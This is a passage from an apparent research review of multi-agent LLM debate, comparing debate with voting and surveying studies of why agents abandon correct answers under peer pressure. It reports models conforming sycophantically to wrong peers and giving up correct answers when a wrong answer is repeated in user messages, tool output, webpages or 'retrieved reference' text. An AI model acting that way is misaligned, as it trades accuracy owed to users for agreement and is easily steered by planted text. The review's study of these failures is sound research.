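Zhu and colleagues tried to give correct answers more weight in debate by training the agents. The agents learned to state a confidence from 0 to 10 that matched how often they were right, and to take other agents' confidence into account. In theory, this makes beliefs drift towards the truth. Their methods also included starting from a more varied set of answers. On six benchmarks, these methods beat both ordinary debate and a majority vote. The training rewarded correct answers as well as accurate confidence,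 so isolating the effect of confidence would require comparing the debate with a vote among agents given the same training.

### A theory in which debate wins

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, start from different assumptions and prove that debate is more accurate than a vote on the opening answers. In their model, agents try to work out the right way to interpret a question. Let $\theta$ be an interpretation, $x$ the question and $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ the responses that an agent has read. By Bayes' rule, the agent's belief in $\theta$ is proportional to

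$$P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta).$$

In the product on the right, one response can outweigh several others. Suppose an agent thinks the question about time zones is twice as likely to concern only a country's mainland as to include its overseas territories. It reads two short answers of "Russia", each 1.5 times as likely under the mainland reading, and one detailed list of French territories, which is 12 times as likely under the overseas reading. The odds of the mainland reading against the overseas reading are now $2 \times 1.5 \times 1.5 = 4.5$ to 12, so the agent gives the overseas reading a probability of 73%, even though two of the three responses are evidence for the mainland reading.

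Hu and colleagues' theorem assumes that at least one opening response fits the correct interpretation better than any other, and that the responses are independent of one another once the interpretation is fixed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that agents may violate the independence assumption if they copy each other or share strong biases.

Estornell and Liu (2024) had used nearly the same model a year earlier, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. If five responses instead of two are "Russia", the odds in the example become $2 \times 1.5^5 \approx 15$ to 12, and the agent stays with the mainland reading. The formula counts every repetition as new evidence, so enough weak responses can outweigh any strong one. Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar responses grows, the interpretation they share comes to determine the next answer completely.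 With more and more identical agents, the chance that a round changes the group's favourite interpretation approaches zero. They also prove that the more agents share a misconception, the less accurate the agents are on average when the debate ends.

Estornell and Liu tested how strongly a majority influences GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They gave the models 11 prepared responses and varied how many supported a randomly chosen answer. The more responses supported that answer, the more likely the models were to repeat it. Showing the models only the five most varied responses weakened the effect.

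In Estornell and Liu's accuracy tests, six copies of a model debated for up to ten rounds. Debate usually beat a single agent, sometimes by a wide margin (GPT-3.5 rose from 53% to 88% on arithmetic). They did not compare debate with a majority vote, so these gains may come from having six attempts at the question.

### Which assumption decides?

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that Choi's and Hu's results are compatible. In their view, debate does not change accuracy on average if the agents are alike and influence one another equally, but it helps if an agent contributes an especially informative correct response.

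The two cases differ in whether agents can recognise a correct argument when they read one, and whether that argument can outweigh a larger number of wrong ones. In Choi and colleagues' model, some agents usually have the right answer too, but it influences their peers no more than a wrong answer would. Whether a correct argument has more influence in practice depends on the AI models and the task, so a proof cannot settle it.

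In Hu and colleagues' own results, the effect of debate varied by model. On six benchmarks, seven copies of a model either voted immediately or debated for up to ten rounds. Debate scored higher than the vote in 15 of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark, tied in one and scored lower in six. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained on all six benchmarks, by between 0.8 and 4.1 points. The small models were less consistent. On a set of reasoning problems, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81.8% with a vote to 74.0% with debate, and Qwen2.5-7B from 76.6% to 72.2%.

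Most of the individual differences are within the margin of error, but Gemini improved in all six cases, which is harder to attribute to chance. This is the best evidence here that a capable model can benefit from its peers' arguments. However, the comparison favours debate, because a ten-round debate produces about ten times as many responses as the vote. It also lacks a reflection control to test whether seven Gemini agents would improve as much by revising their answers alone.

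Yoa and colleagues suggest holding a debate only when it is likely to help. One agent, the leader, answers alone. If the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer show that it was unsure, it consults one other agent at a time. They prove that the gain in accuracy over the leader alone is at least

$$P(\text{unsure}) \times \rho \times \delta,$$

where $\rho$ is the chance that a consulted agent supplies a useful correct response and $\delta$ is how much such a response improves the leader's chance of being right. If the leader is unsure about 30% of the questions, $\rho$ is 0.4 and $\delta$ is 0.25, accuracy rises by at least 3 percentage points. According to their tests, the method is about as accurate as other multi-agent methods at little more than the cost of one agent.

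The proof assumes that consulting agents with nothing useful to offer does no harm on average, which may not be true. The method also leaves out questions on which the leader is confidently wrong, and models often repeat that kind of error.

### Revising with peers or without them

Bertalanič and Fortuna designed their experiment to separate the effect of peers' arguments from everything else in a debate. Teams of ten identical agents answered a question, revised twice and then voted. The revisions took place in one of three ways:

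- In a debate, each agent saw the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of its nine peers.
- In solitary revision, each agent got the same instructions but saw only its own previous answer.
- In a further control, each agent saw its peers' reasoning about *other* problems. This tests whether a longer prompt and a second attempt are enough to change the results.

The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems with unusually large numbers, and from difficult university-level subjects in the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Qwen2.5-7B answered 1,017 of the arithmetic problems. In every other case, the researchers used 100 questions and ran each test three times.

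| Questions | Model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Solitary revision | Tokens per problem, debate and solitary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 and 5,396 |
| Arithmetic | Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 and 10,707 |
| Arithmetic | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 and 5,335 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 and 6,170 |
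| Multiple choice | Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 and 12,831 |
| Multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 and 7,009 |

Debate never beat solitary revision in these six tests. The arithmetic results for Qwen and Ministral are the most convincing, because Qwen answered many questions and Ministral's gap is very large. Llama's differences are not statistically significant. Ministral's gap on the multiple-choice questions is ten answers out of 300, from only 100 different questions, so it is weak evidence.

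Qwen did better on arithmetic after reading solutions to other problems than after reading its peers' solutions to the same problem. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated solutions may have contained useful calculation methods. Even so, nine attempts at the actual problem ought to help more.

The researchers repeated Qwen's tests at a higher temperature to make the opening answers vary more. On the multiple-choice questions, debate then scored 61.7% and solitary revision 60.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Debate's score had hardly changed, but solitary revision's had dropped by almost seven points, so its earlier lead on these questions may have been partly luck.

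### How correct answers get lost

Bertalanič and Fortuna identify three ways in which debate fails, and different models suffer from different ones.

The most common problem is conformity. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen agents gave the answer most popular among their peers 85.5% of the time. Teams that debated reached 90.1% agreement, compared with 81.7% when agents revised their answers alone, but the debating teams were less accurate. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this conformity sycophancy, but the popular answer is often correct, and their measure does not distinguish agents that had a good reason to adopt it from agents that gave in.

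Ministral's trouble with arithmetic was different. An agent that had the right answer lost it 70.0% of the time after reading its peers, and an agent with a wrong answer corrected it only 10.7% of the time. The long prompt seems to have disrupted their calculations, an effect Bertalanič and Fortuna call contextual fragility. Agreement fell compared with solitary revision, so the agents weren't giving in to a majority. In 100 cases, Ministral's team was right after solitary revision but wrong after debate. In 56 of them, most of the agents had been right before the debate began, so an immediate vote would have succeeded.

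The last way a group can fail is by outvoting a member who has the correct answer. After debate, at least one Ministral agent had the right answer to 53.0% of the arithmetic problems, but the team got only 20.7% right. This gap of 32.3 points is not specific to debate, since in five of the six tests the gap was larger after solitary revision. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama's gap was 41.7 points after solitary revision and 24.3 after debate. A large gap doesn't necessarily mean the vote is faulty, because at least one of ten agents will often pick the right option out of four by luck. This is more likely when agents work alone, because they spread their answers more widely.

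The averages for individual agents show why these groups gained so little from talking. On arithmetic, the average Llama agent was right 36.9% of the time after debate and only 32.2% after solitary revision. For Qwen, the figures were 56.1% and 54.0%. So debate made these agents *better* on average, but it left less for the vote to correct:

| Arithmetic problems | Average agent | Team vote | Added by voting |
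|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, debate | 36.9% | 39.3% | 2.4 points |
| Llama, solitary revision | 32.2% | 41.0% | 8.8 points |
| Qwen, debate | 56.1% | 58.8% | 2.7 points |
| Qwen, solitary revision | 54.0% | 61.0% | 7.0 points |

Debate made the individual agents more accurate but less independent, and the loss of independence cancelled the improvement when the group returned one answer by vote. An experimenter who measured only the individual agents would conclude that debate works. Debate might be the better choice if each agent later had to act on its own answer.

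### What does a debate cost?

According to the token counts in Bertalanič and Fortuna's results table, debate used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as solitary revision, though their summary gives the lower figure as 2.1. The agents read, rather than wrote, nearly all the extra tokens. For Qwen on arithmetic, reading rose from 3,060 to 15,812 tokens per problem, while writing rose only from 2,336 to 2,428. If each of $N$ agents reads the work of $K$ peers, the reading in each round grows in proportion to $N \times K$.

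The difference in money is usually smaller, because AI companies tend to charge less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes. If the tokens it writes cost four times as much as those it reads, Qwen's debate costs 2.1 times as much as solitary revision instead of 3.4 times.

Having agents read fewer peers' responses saves money with little loss of accuracy. When each Qwen agent saw responses from two peers instead of nine, the debate used less than half as many tokens. Accuracy was unchanged at 60.7% on the multiple-choice questions and slightly higher on arithmetic, at 59.7%. Both scores were still lower than when agents revised their answers alone.

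Stopping early also helps. Hu and colleagues end a debate when the distribution of correct answers among the judges has been stable for two rounds. This shortened their debates from ten rounds to between two and eight, and reduced accuracy by at most about one percentage point. As they describe it, the rule requires knowing how many judges are correct, so a designer would have to use questions with known answers to set the number of rounds.

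On some tasks, one careful agent is enough. Bertalanič and Fortuna gave a single Qwen agent more room to write and told it to check its work. It got 66.7% of the multiple-choice questions right using 619 tokens per question, while the debate got 60.7% right using 17,401. But on arithmetic the single agent got only 43.5% right, far below any of the ten-agent teams. Making several attempts at the arithmetic questions was worth the extra tokens, but having the agents discuss their answers was not.

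### Do the results hold for the strongest models?

The accuracy tests above do not answer this question, because the most capable models in them were GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. Bertalanič and Fortuna leave open whether their findings apply to frontier models and to models that reason at length before answering. In their one test of a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, debate scored 58.6% on arithmetic, while revising alone scored 63.0%. The 32B agents gave the popular answer 95.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the 7B agents.

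Discussion could become more or less useful as models get stronger. A stronger model may be better at telling a sound argument from a bad one, which debate needs to beat a vote. But stronger models also make more similar mistakes, so when they get a question wrong, it is less likely that any agent has a correct argument to offer.

Recent work on newer models mostly does not measure accuracy. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) studies committees of two or three agents, some made up entirely of GPT-5.6 models and others of models from different families. The committees discuss 50 opinion questions, which have no correct answers, so the experiment can show how positions change but not whether they improve. The peer-review test described earlier comes closer to measuring accuracy. In that test, exchanging reviews did not bring the models' ratings closer to the human ratings.

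If a group debates, it may be best to check its answers first. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that one round of debate removed almost all disagreement, and that by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. A verification step corrected errors when run before the debate but had no effect when run after it.

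## Why do agents give up correct answers when others disagree?

An agent that drops a correct answer because its peers disagree may have reasoned well. Suppose it answers yes to a yes/no question and three peers answer no. If all four are right 70% of the time and err independently, the odds in favour of no are $(7/3)^3/(7/3) = 49/9$, so no is right about 84% of the time. The agent should switch, although it will give up a correct answer in the other 16% of cases. If it had good grounds to be 95% sure of its own answer, it should keep it, because yes would still be right about 60% of the time. If the three peers had copied one another, their agreement would count as a single vote, and an agent that is right 70% of the time would have no reason to prefer either answer.

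An agent's switch from a right answer to a wrong one is therefore not enough to show sycophancy towards other agents. A better test is whether the agent follows its peers as readily when they are wrong as when they are right, and whether good reasons persuade it more than bad ones.

### Do agents follow right peers more than wrong ones?

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measures how often an agent keeps a correct answer when its peers agree on a wrong one (resistance) and how often it accepts a correct answer from its peers after making a mistake (receptivity).

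Adding an agent's resistance and receptivity gives a rough test of its judgement, because the total is well above 100% only if the agent can tell right answers from wrong ones. An agent that always copies its peers has a resistance of 0% and a receptivity of 100%, and one that never copies them has the reverse. An agent that copies 60% of the time, whether its peers are right or wrong, has 40% and 60%, which also total 100%.

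The figures for such a test come from Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*. Four small open models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions alone and then answered again after reading messages from six simulated peers. The messages gave an answer, such as "I go with (B)", but no reasons. When all six peers agreed, the results were:

| Model | Resistance | Receptivity | Total |
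|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.5% | 98.2% | 102.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.7% | 39.9% | 78.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.6% | 5.0% | 86.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.4% | 59.0% | 79.4 |

Qwen copied almost all of its peers' answers and Gemma copied almost none, but neither showed much sign of judging them. The peers also led models with different wrong answers to converge on the same one. When a model's first answer was wrong and all six peers agreed on one wrong answer, the model ended on the peers' answer 56.8% of the time.

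Models may be easier to mislead than to correct, but the difference is smaller than Qu and colleagues conclude. When all six peers were wrong, models lost a correct answer 62.9% of the time, and when all six were right, models gained one 51.5% of the time, a gap of 11 percentage points. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that part of this gap may arise because the questions a model first gets wrong are harder. They base their conclusion on a comparison with a baseline in which the peers disagreed. Relative to that baseline, six wrong peers raised the rate of harmful switches by 47.3 points, while six right peers raised the rate of corrections by only 18.8. This comparison exaggerates the difference because three peers in the baseline backed the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one, so the models had already made many of the possible corrections.

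### Does it matter what reasons the peers give?

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, varied the quality of the arguments for a wrong answer. They chose 400 humanities questions on which Llama 3.1 8B, working alone, gave the correct option a probability above 80%. They then showed it two sets of arguments for a wrong option, written by three other models. One set was meant to persuade, and the other was deliberately weak, almost nonsensical.

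They also varied how the arguments reached the model. Chat software labels each message as coming from the user, from the model itself or from a tool such as a search engine. The same arguments can therefore appear in a user's message, as the model's own earlier replies, or as a tool's output. The table shows how often Llama chose the wrong option that the peers supported or another wrong one:

| How the arguments appeared | Strong reasons | Weak reasons |
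|---|---|---|
| User's message, three unnamed viewpoints | 35.8% | 10.3% |
| The same, plus a line saying that all three agree | 81.0% | 45.5% |
| User's message, three named models, plus the line | 75.8% | 30.3% |
| Model's own earlier replies | 97.8% | 93.0% |
| Tool output | 98.0% | 99.8% |

Strong reasons in a user's message were much more likely than weak ones to make the model give up a correct answer. But the line announcing agreement, which added no argument, raised the rate at which it did so by 45 points when the reasons were strong. The quality of the arguments hardly mattered when they appeared as the model's own replies or as tool output.

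Llama was at least partly sensitive to reasons, then, though every strong argument here supported a wrong answer, so the experiment shows that it responds to persuasive writing and not that it can recognise a sound argument. It also had to answer immediately, because the prompt ended with the words "The correct answer is". (*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) uses a similar forced answer to look for switches that are fixed before the agent reasons.)

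### Asch and the two kinds of conformity

Researchers often compare these results with experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. A participant saw a line and had to say which of three others matched it in length, a task that people working alone find easy. The rest of the group secretly worked for Asch. They answered first, and on some trials they all named the same wrong line.

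Participants gave the group's wrong answer on about 32% of those trials, and about 75% of participants did so at least once. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, an article on how social psychology presents its findings, points out that the other 68% or so of answers were independent and that some participants never gave in. It also notes that participants may have been unsure about the artificial task as well as afraid of disapproval.

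In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard named these two explanations. *Informational conformity* means following others because they may know better, as when a participant thinks "perhaps I'm sitting at a bad angle". *Normative conformity* means following them to be accepted or to avoid conflict, as when a participant can see the right line but goes along with the group to avoid looking foolish.

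Normative conformity is close to what researchers mean by sycophancy between agents, but informational conformity can be excessive too. An agent that counts six copies of one opinion as six independent opinions will give in too easily, even if it has nothing like a wish to be liked.

### How often do debates lose the right answer?

The simulated peers in these tests never change their answers. In a real debate, a wrong agent can also give in to a right one. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied how often wrong agents fail to do so. They define sycophancy in a debate as excessive agreement in which an agent puts harmony ahead of its assigned task. This means giving up a correct answer to match another agent's incorrect one.

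Their main measure, the disagreement collapse rate, starts from the questions on which the agents disagree and at least one is right. Call this set $PD_0$. At the end of the debate, the group can be in one of four states: all right ($PA$), all wrong with the same answer ($NA$), all wrong with different answers ($ND$), or still divided with at least one agent right ($PD$). The rate is

$$\text{DCR} = \frac{|(NA \cup ND \cup PD) \cap PD_0|}{|PD_0|}.$$

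Suppose two agents debate 100 questions, and on each question one agent starts out right and the other wrong. After the debate, both are right on 20, both give the same wrong answer on 30, and they still disagree on 50. The collapse rate is $(30 + 50)/100 = 80\%$, but the agent that started out right gave in on only 30 questions. The rate also counts the 50 questions on which the agents still disagree, where that agent may have kept its answer throughout.

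Yao and colleagues ran five-round debates among copies of Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.3 70B on commonsense questions and on MMLU-Pro, with these collapse rates:

| | Commonsense, pair | Commonsense, three | MMLU-Pro, pair | MMLU-Pro, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.7% | 43.4% | 62.7% | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.4% | 49.4% | 62.1% | 36.6% |

The rate of 86.4% is far above the 50% that a pair would have if it settled every disagreement by tossing a coin, but it fell to 41.2% when a judge had to choose between the two Llama agents' answers. The rate fell partly because a group with a judge cannot end in disagreement. The accuracy of the group's answers rose only from 83.7% to 85.3%.

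A pair that disagrees is always split one against one, but a group of three often starts with two agents right, so following the majority produces the correct answer. This could explain the lower rates in groups of three, which Yao and colleagues instead read as a sign that larger groups resist sycophancy better.

Another model, GPT-5-mini, rated how much each agent echoed the others without reasoning for itself, as a measure of sycophancy. Agents with higher ratings abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90 across the commonsense debates. This suggests that sycophancy contributes to the lost answers, but the rater would probably judge an agent that had just swapped a right answer for a peer's wrong one to be echoing, whatever caused the swap.

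The researchers also wrote prompts for eight temperaments, from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony ahead of accuracy. On the commonsense questions, pairs of Qwen agents scored lowest, 82.0%, when both were peacemakers. The best combination scored 83.9%, and agents with no assigned temperament scored 83.6%. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing troublemakers and peacemakers, which generally did better than making every agent agreeable. But the best combination beat ordinary agents by only 0.3 points, and the researchers picked it from 45 after seeing the results. When a Qwen agent was paired with a Llama agent, two troublemakers did best.

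*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) counted how often agents changed their answers during debate. Groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, debated for two rounds. On commonsense questions, the majority answer was less accurate after the debate than before it for all ten combinations of models. The largest loss was on MMLU, where the majority accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. On school mathematics, six combinations improved and four got worse.

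Among the agents that changed between right and wrong, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Accuracy fell as a result, but the count alone doesn't show that wrong arguments were more persuasive than right ones, because accurate agents have more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. For example, an agent that starts with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and switches 10% of each, loses eight right answers and gains two.

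An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues see this as evidence of social influence. The pattern may also reflect the difficulty of the questions, because when only one agent in three gets a question right, that agent is probably unsure of its answer.

They then tried a prompt that promised the agents a fixed payoff for each correct answer and told them to maximise the total. Paying survey respondents for correct answers makes their replies about politics less partisan. The prompt didn't significantly reduce the agents' harmful switches, and in many cases the number rose. If the agents had known the right answer and switched only to be polite, a reward for accuracy should have reduced the switches. The result is easier to explain if the agents took their peers' answers as evidence, though a promised payoff that never arrives may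 be too weak an incentive to test this.

### Does it matter who the peers are?

If agents conform only because their peers may know better, a label unrelated to the peers' knowledge should not affect whether they conform. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, September 2026) tested this with 12 open models. Each model saw seven simulated peers agree on a wrong answer. The tasks included general knowledge, logic and a text version of Asch's line-comparison task.

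When the prompt did not mention groups, the models adopted their peers' wrong answer 13.3% of the time. In other runs, the prompt identified the peers as members of the model's own group or of a different one. The groups were AI systems and humans, two families of models, or the meaningless labels "Blue" and "Green". Averaged over the three kinds of group, conformity rose to 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they did not. It fell furthest, to 4.2%, when the peers belonged to the other colour group.

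People react to group labels in the same direction as agents, but more strongly. In a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, conformity was 32% without groups, 58% when the majority came from the participant's own group and 8% when it came from another group.

A colour doesn't indicate who is right, so the change it causes isn't justified. The majority was always wrong, so a model that ignored it would have had a perfect score, and lower conformity here doesn't mean better judgement. The increase in conformity within a group was small, and it wasn't statistically significant when the groups were model families. Asking the models to reason before answering roughly halved conformity and removed most of the effects of group identity.

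### How much conformity remains without a speaker?

A message such as "Alice: I'm fairly sure the answer is B" shows a model both a peer and the words "the answer is B". *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, July 2026) separated the two by removing the peer. Six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered each question from Qu and colleagues' experiment, saw a wrong answer asserted six times, and answered again.

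| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question | 19.7% |
| "The answer is B", six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same, from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% |
| Six named peers in conversational language | 66.8% |
| A panel of six expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the effect remained when the text had no speaker. Compared with this unattributed text, numbered people were slightly less persuasive, named peers were about as persuasive, and only the expert panel was clearly more persuasive. The effect also remained when the six lines used different wording. It nearly disappeared, at 15.2%, when the lines named a nonexistent option, so the models weren't reacting to just any interruption.

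Hu and Qu tested whether the models were deferring to the user, the implied speaker of any text in a chat prompt, instead of to peers. When the wrong answer appeared in an unknown webpage or a corrupted log, the models still lost 74.8% and 67.7% of their correct answers, respectively. In a separate test with two models, losses were 98.9% when the repeated lines were labelled a "retrieved reference" and 52.0% when the same lines were labelled an unrelated random string. The models seem to treat the repeated answer as evidence and to give it more weight when its source looks reliable.

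The models didn't judge that evidence well. When the lines were attributed to no one, the models kept 33.5% of their correct answers against six wrong lines and adopted the right answer from six correct lines 63.1% of the time, for a total of 96.6 on the earlier test. When the lines were attributed to an expert panel, the figures were 20.6% and 78.4%, for a total of 99.0. The panel made the models copy more but didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

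Repetition itself may cause some of the changes, even when the repeated answer matches the model's own. When the six lines repeated the *correct* answer without attributing it to a speaker, the models still abandoned 25.7% of the answers they had got right.

Qu and colleagues found that models lost 62.9% of their correct answers when faced with six peers. Hu and Qu got a similar rate from the same questions without any peers, so most of those losses probably weren't a response to other agents as such. A reflection control, like the one Hao and colleagues used, subtracts only the changes a model makes when it reconsiders alone, so it can't show how many of the remaining changes would have occurred if the same answer had appeared in a log file. Neither Yao and colleagues nor Wynn and colleagues ran a version without speakers, so their debates don't show how much of the loss was social.

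Comparisons are more reliable when they keep the answers the same and vary only who gives them. Soffer and colleagues' 13.3% could come largely from the text, but the difference between 16.7% and 7.6% must come from the labels.

The practical danger for a group of agents is the same whether or not the repeated answer is attributed to a speaker. An agent that abandons a correct answer because it has read "the answer is B" several times will also do so in a debate when its peers repeat that answer.

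### Do models give in only when they are unsure?

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six much stronger models in October 2026, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in ten sentences 100 times. One sentence was "Despite its plain appearance, the soup at the small roadside café was surprisingly ____". The replies show which words each model tends to use and how often it uses each one.

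The model then chose between two of these words, or between its favourite and a word it had never used. Each question also offered two unrelated words. The model answered first alone, then after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the less popular word of the pair. With ten other participants, the share of answers that matched theirs rose by 49 percentage points on average if the model sometimes used that word itself. It rose by 30 points for an unused word with nearly the same meaning, and by 0 for an unused word with a very different meaning.

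For words the model already used, the effect ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Increasing the number of participants from five to ten made little difference on average.

So frontier models conform, but mainly when choosing between answers they already find acceptable. This looks more like informational conformity than like the behaviour of Asch's participants, who repeated answers they could see were wrong. But several words can fit each blank, so the models weren't giving up correct answers, and the experiment has no control condition without speakers.

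Uncertainty explains much less in small models. Hu and Qu found that a model's initial confidence barely predicted which correct answers it would give up. Even when a model had given its correct answer a probability above 99%, the unattributed wrong lines overturned it between 52% and 70% of the time. After switching, the models gave their new wrong answers an average probability of 92%, so weighting a group's answers by confidence would not catch these errors.

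No experiment here tests small and frontier models on the same task, so the difference between them could come from the tasks. One task, filling in a missing word, is a matter of taste, while Hu and Qu pushed each model towards the wrong option it had found most plausible.

### Is any of the conformity normative?

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested for normative conformity by asking whether a group should display a banana or an apple in a room, a question with no right answer. The prompt told a model, for example, that it privately preferred the apple and that the people it had asked preferred the banana. The model then voted.

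One version of the prompt said the ballot was secret, and another said everyone would see the model's name and vote. The peers' opinions were the same in both, so any difference must come from being observed. Four of the six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 70B) voted with their peers more often when the vote was public. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to publicity, but it conformed more when told it would go on working with the same people, and much more when told the vote would count in its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B reacted to none of these three changes.

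Bito and colleagues compared this with informational conformity by adding that the peers had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting. Five of the six models became more likely to follow the peers. In Llama 3.1 70B, the two kinds of statement changed the early layers' activations in different directions, which suggests that the model processes them differently even though it votes the same way.

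These results are the best evidence here that something besides information affects agents' answers, but they have limits. The prompt assigned the model its preference, so the model was giving up an instruction rather than a conclusion it had reached. Bito and colleagues ran each version 120 times, but three of the models ran at temperature 0, where repeated runs are nearly identical and add little evidence. Voting politely about fruit also doesn't show that an agent would give up a correct answer to be accepted.

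*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that a norm requires a stake, something that agents act as if they care about and that other agents can affect. Anagnou and Salge object that much current research writes the stakes into the prompt and so cannot reveal any that the models already have. Bito and colleagues' performance review is one such prompted stake. An agent in an ordinary debate faces no such review, though its training may have led it to act as if it did.

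Another sign of normative conformity in people is that they go along in public while privately keeping their own view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for a similar pattern in four models by measuring how strongly their activations still represented their original premise after they gave in. The signal was 45% as strong as in agents whose peers had agreed with them for Qwen3.6-27B, 35% for a Gemma model and 6% for a Llama model. For Qwen3.5-4B, which rarely gave in, it was 135% as strong. But in Qwen3.6-27B and the Llama model, just mentioning an alternative weakened the signal about as much as giving in did. A remaining signal also doesn't establish that the model still believes the premise.

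### Is training on human approval the cause?

A common explanation for sycophancy is the way developers turn a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text, into an assistant. They train it on example answers and on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the model may learn to agree with users, and it might then agree with other agents too. Wynn and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause.

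Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base models, which have had no RLHF, with their assistant versions in the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families under three kinds of pressure. The base model gave in at least as often in 10 of the 12 comparisons, which is evidence against the idea that RLHF created the problem. When the wrong arguments appeared as the model's own earlier replies, the Qwen base model gave in 92.0% of the time and the assistant version 37.9%.

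This is strong evidence that small models can acquire the tendency before any training on human approval, but weaker evidence that such training is harmless. The assistant versions had also learned from example answers, which might have reduced conformity while the human ratings increased it. A base model may also give in simply because it is trained to continue documents. In a document where three experts argue for option A, "A" is a likely next word whether or not it is correct.

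Kumarappan and Mujoo also traced where peer pressure acts inside Llama 3.1 8B. They copied the model's internal state from a run without peers into a run with them, one layer at a time. Copying it at layers 10 to 12 had no effect, while copying it at layer 18 or later restored about 97% of the probability that the correct answer had lost. The peers therefore influence the answer between layers 14 and 18 of the model's 32.

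One paper argues that peers suppress the model's normal reasoning instead of activating a special mechanism for agreeing with others. Resetting the 100 internal features that had changed most lowered the probability of the peers' wrong answer by 21.9 percentage points, but raised that of the correct answer by only 3.5 points. The rest went to other wrong options, so suppressed reasoning is at best part of the explanation.

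Kumarappan and Mujoo's results also show how much a conformity rate depends on the prompt, so a single rate is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a different group. In their test, Qwen2.5-7B gave in to three named peers on only 4.8% of the questions. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, the same model gave up 95.5% of its correct answers when six peers disagreed without offering reasons. Kumarappan and Mujoo kept only questions on which the model was confident and showed it the peers' arguments before it answered, while Qu and colleagues asked it to reconsider an answer it had already given.

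### What does one dissenter change?

When Asch had one other person give the correct answer, conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5%. Kumarappan and Mujoo found a similarly large effect when one of three peers argued for the right option. The share of questions on which Llama gave in fell from 75.8% to 5.3% when the peers' arguments came in a user's message. It fell from 97.8% to 24.5% when they appeared as the model's own replies, and to 44.3% when they appeared as tool output.

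A dissenter who stated the correct answer without an argument had 80–90% of the effect of one who gave an argument, which suggests that dissent helped mainly by breaking the unanimity. In another test, Llama saw arguments from four peers in a user's message. It gave in on 80.3% of the questions when all four peers were wrong, but on only 12.8% when three were wrong and one was right. When the same arguments appeared as Llama's own replies, it gave in 60.3% of the time even with one peer who was right.

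Soffer and colleagues found no such benefit. A correct ally from the same group as the wrong majority left conformity almost unchanged. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other group, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%. An ally from the model's own group did slightly lower conformity to a majority of outsiders, from 7.6% to 5.2%.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the contrast. Kumarappan and Mujoo's dissenter faced only two opponents, while Soffer and colleagues' ally faced a much larger majority. Llama had also given in to unanimous peers on most questions, which left far more room for improvement than a rate of 13.3%. Earlier research is divided too. Soffer and colleagues cite one study in which a few correct answers among the peers reduced conformity on visual tasks, and another in which a correct ally increased conformity in most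 models.

In all these tests, the experimenters scripted a dissenter that could not change its answer. In a real group, any dissenter has to come from among the agents themselves, and Wynn and colleagues found that an agent is most likely to give up a correct answer when no other agent shares it.

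## What is an agreement reached by discussion worth as evidence?

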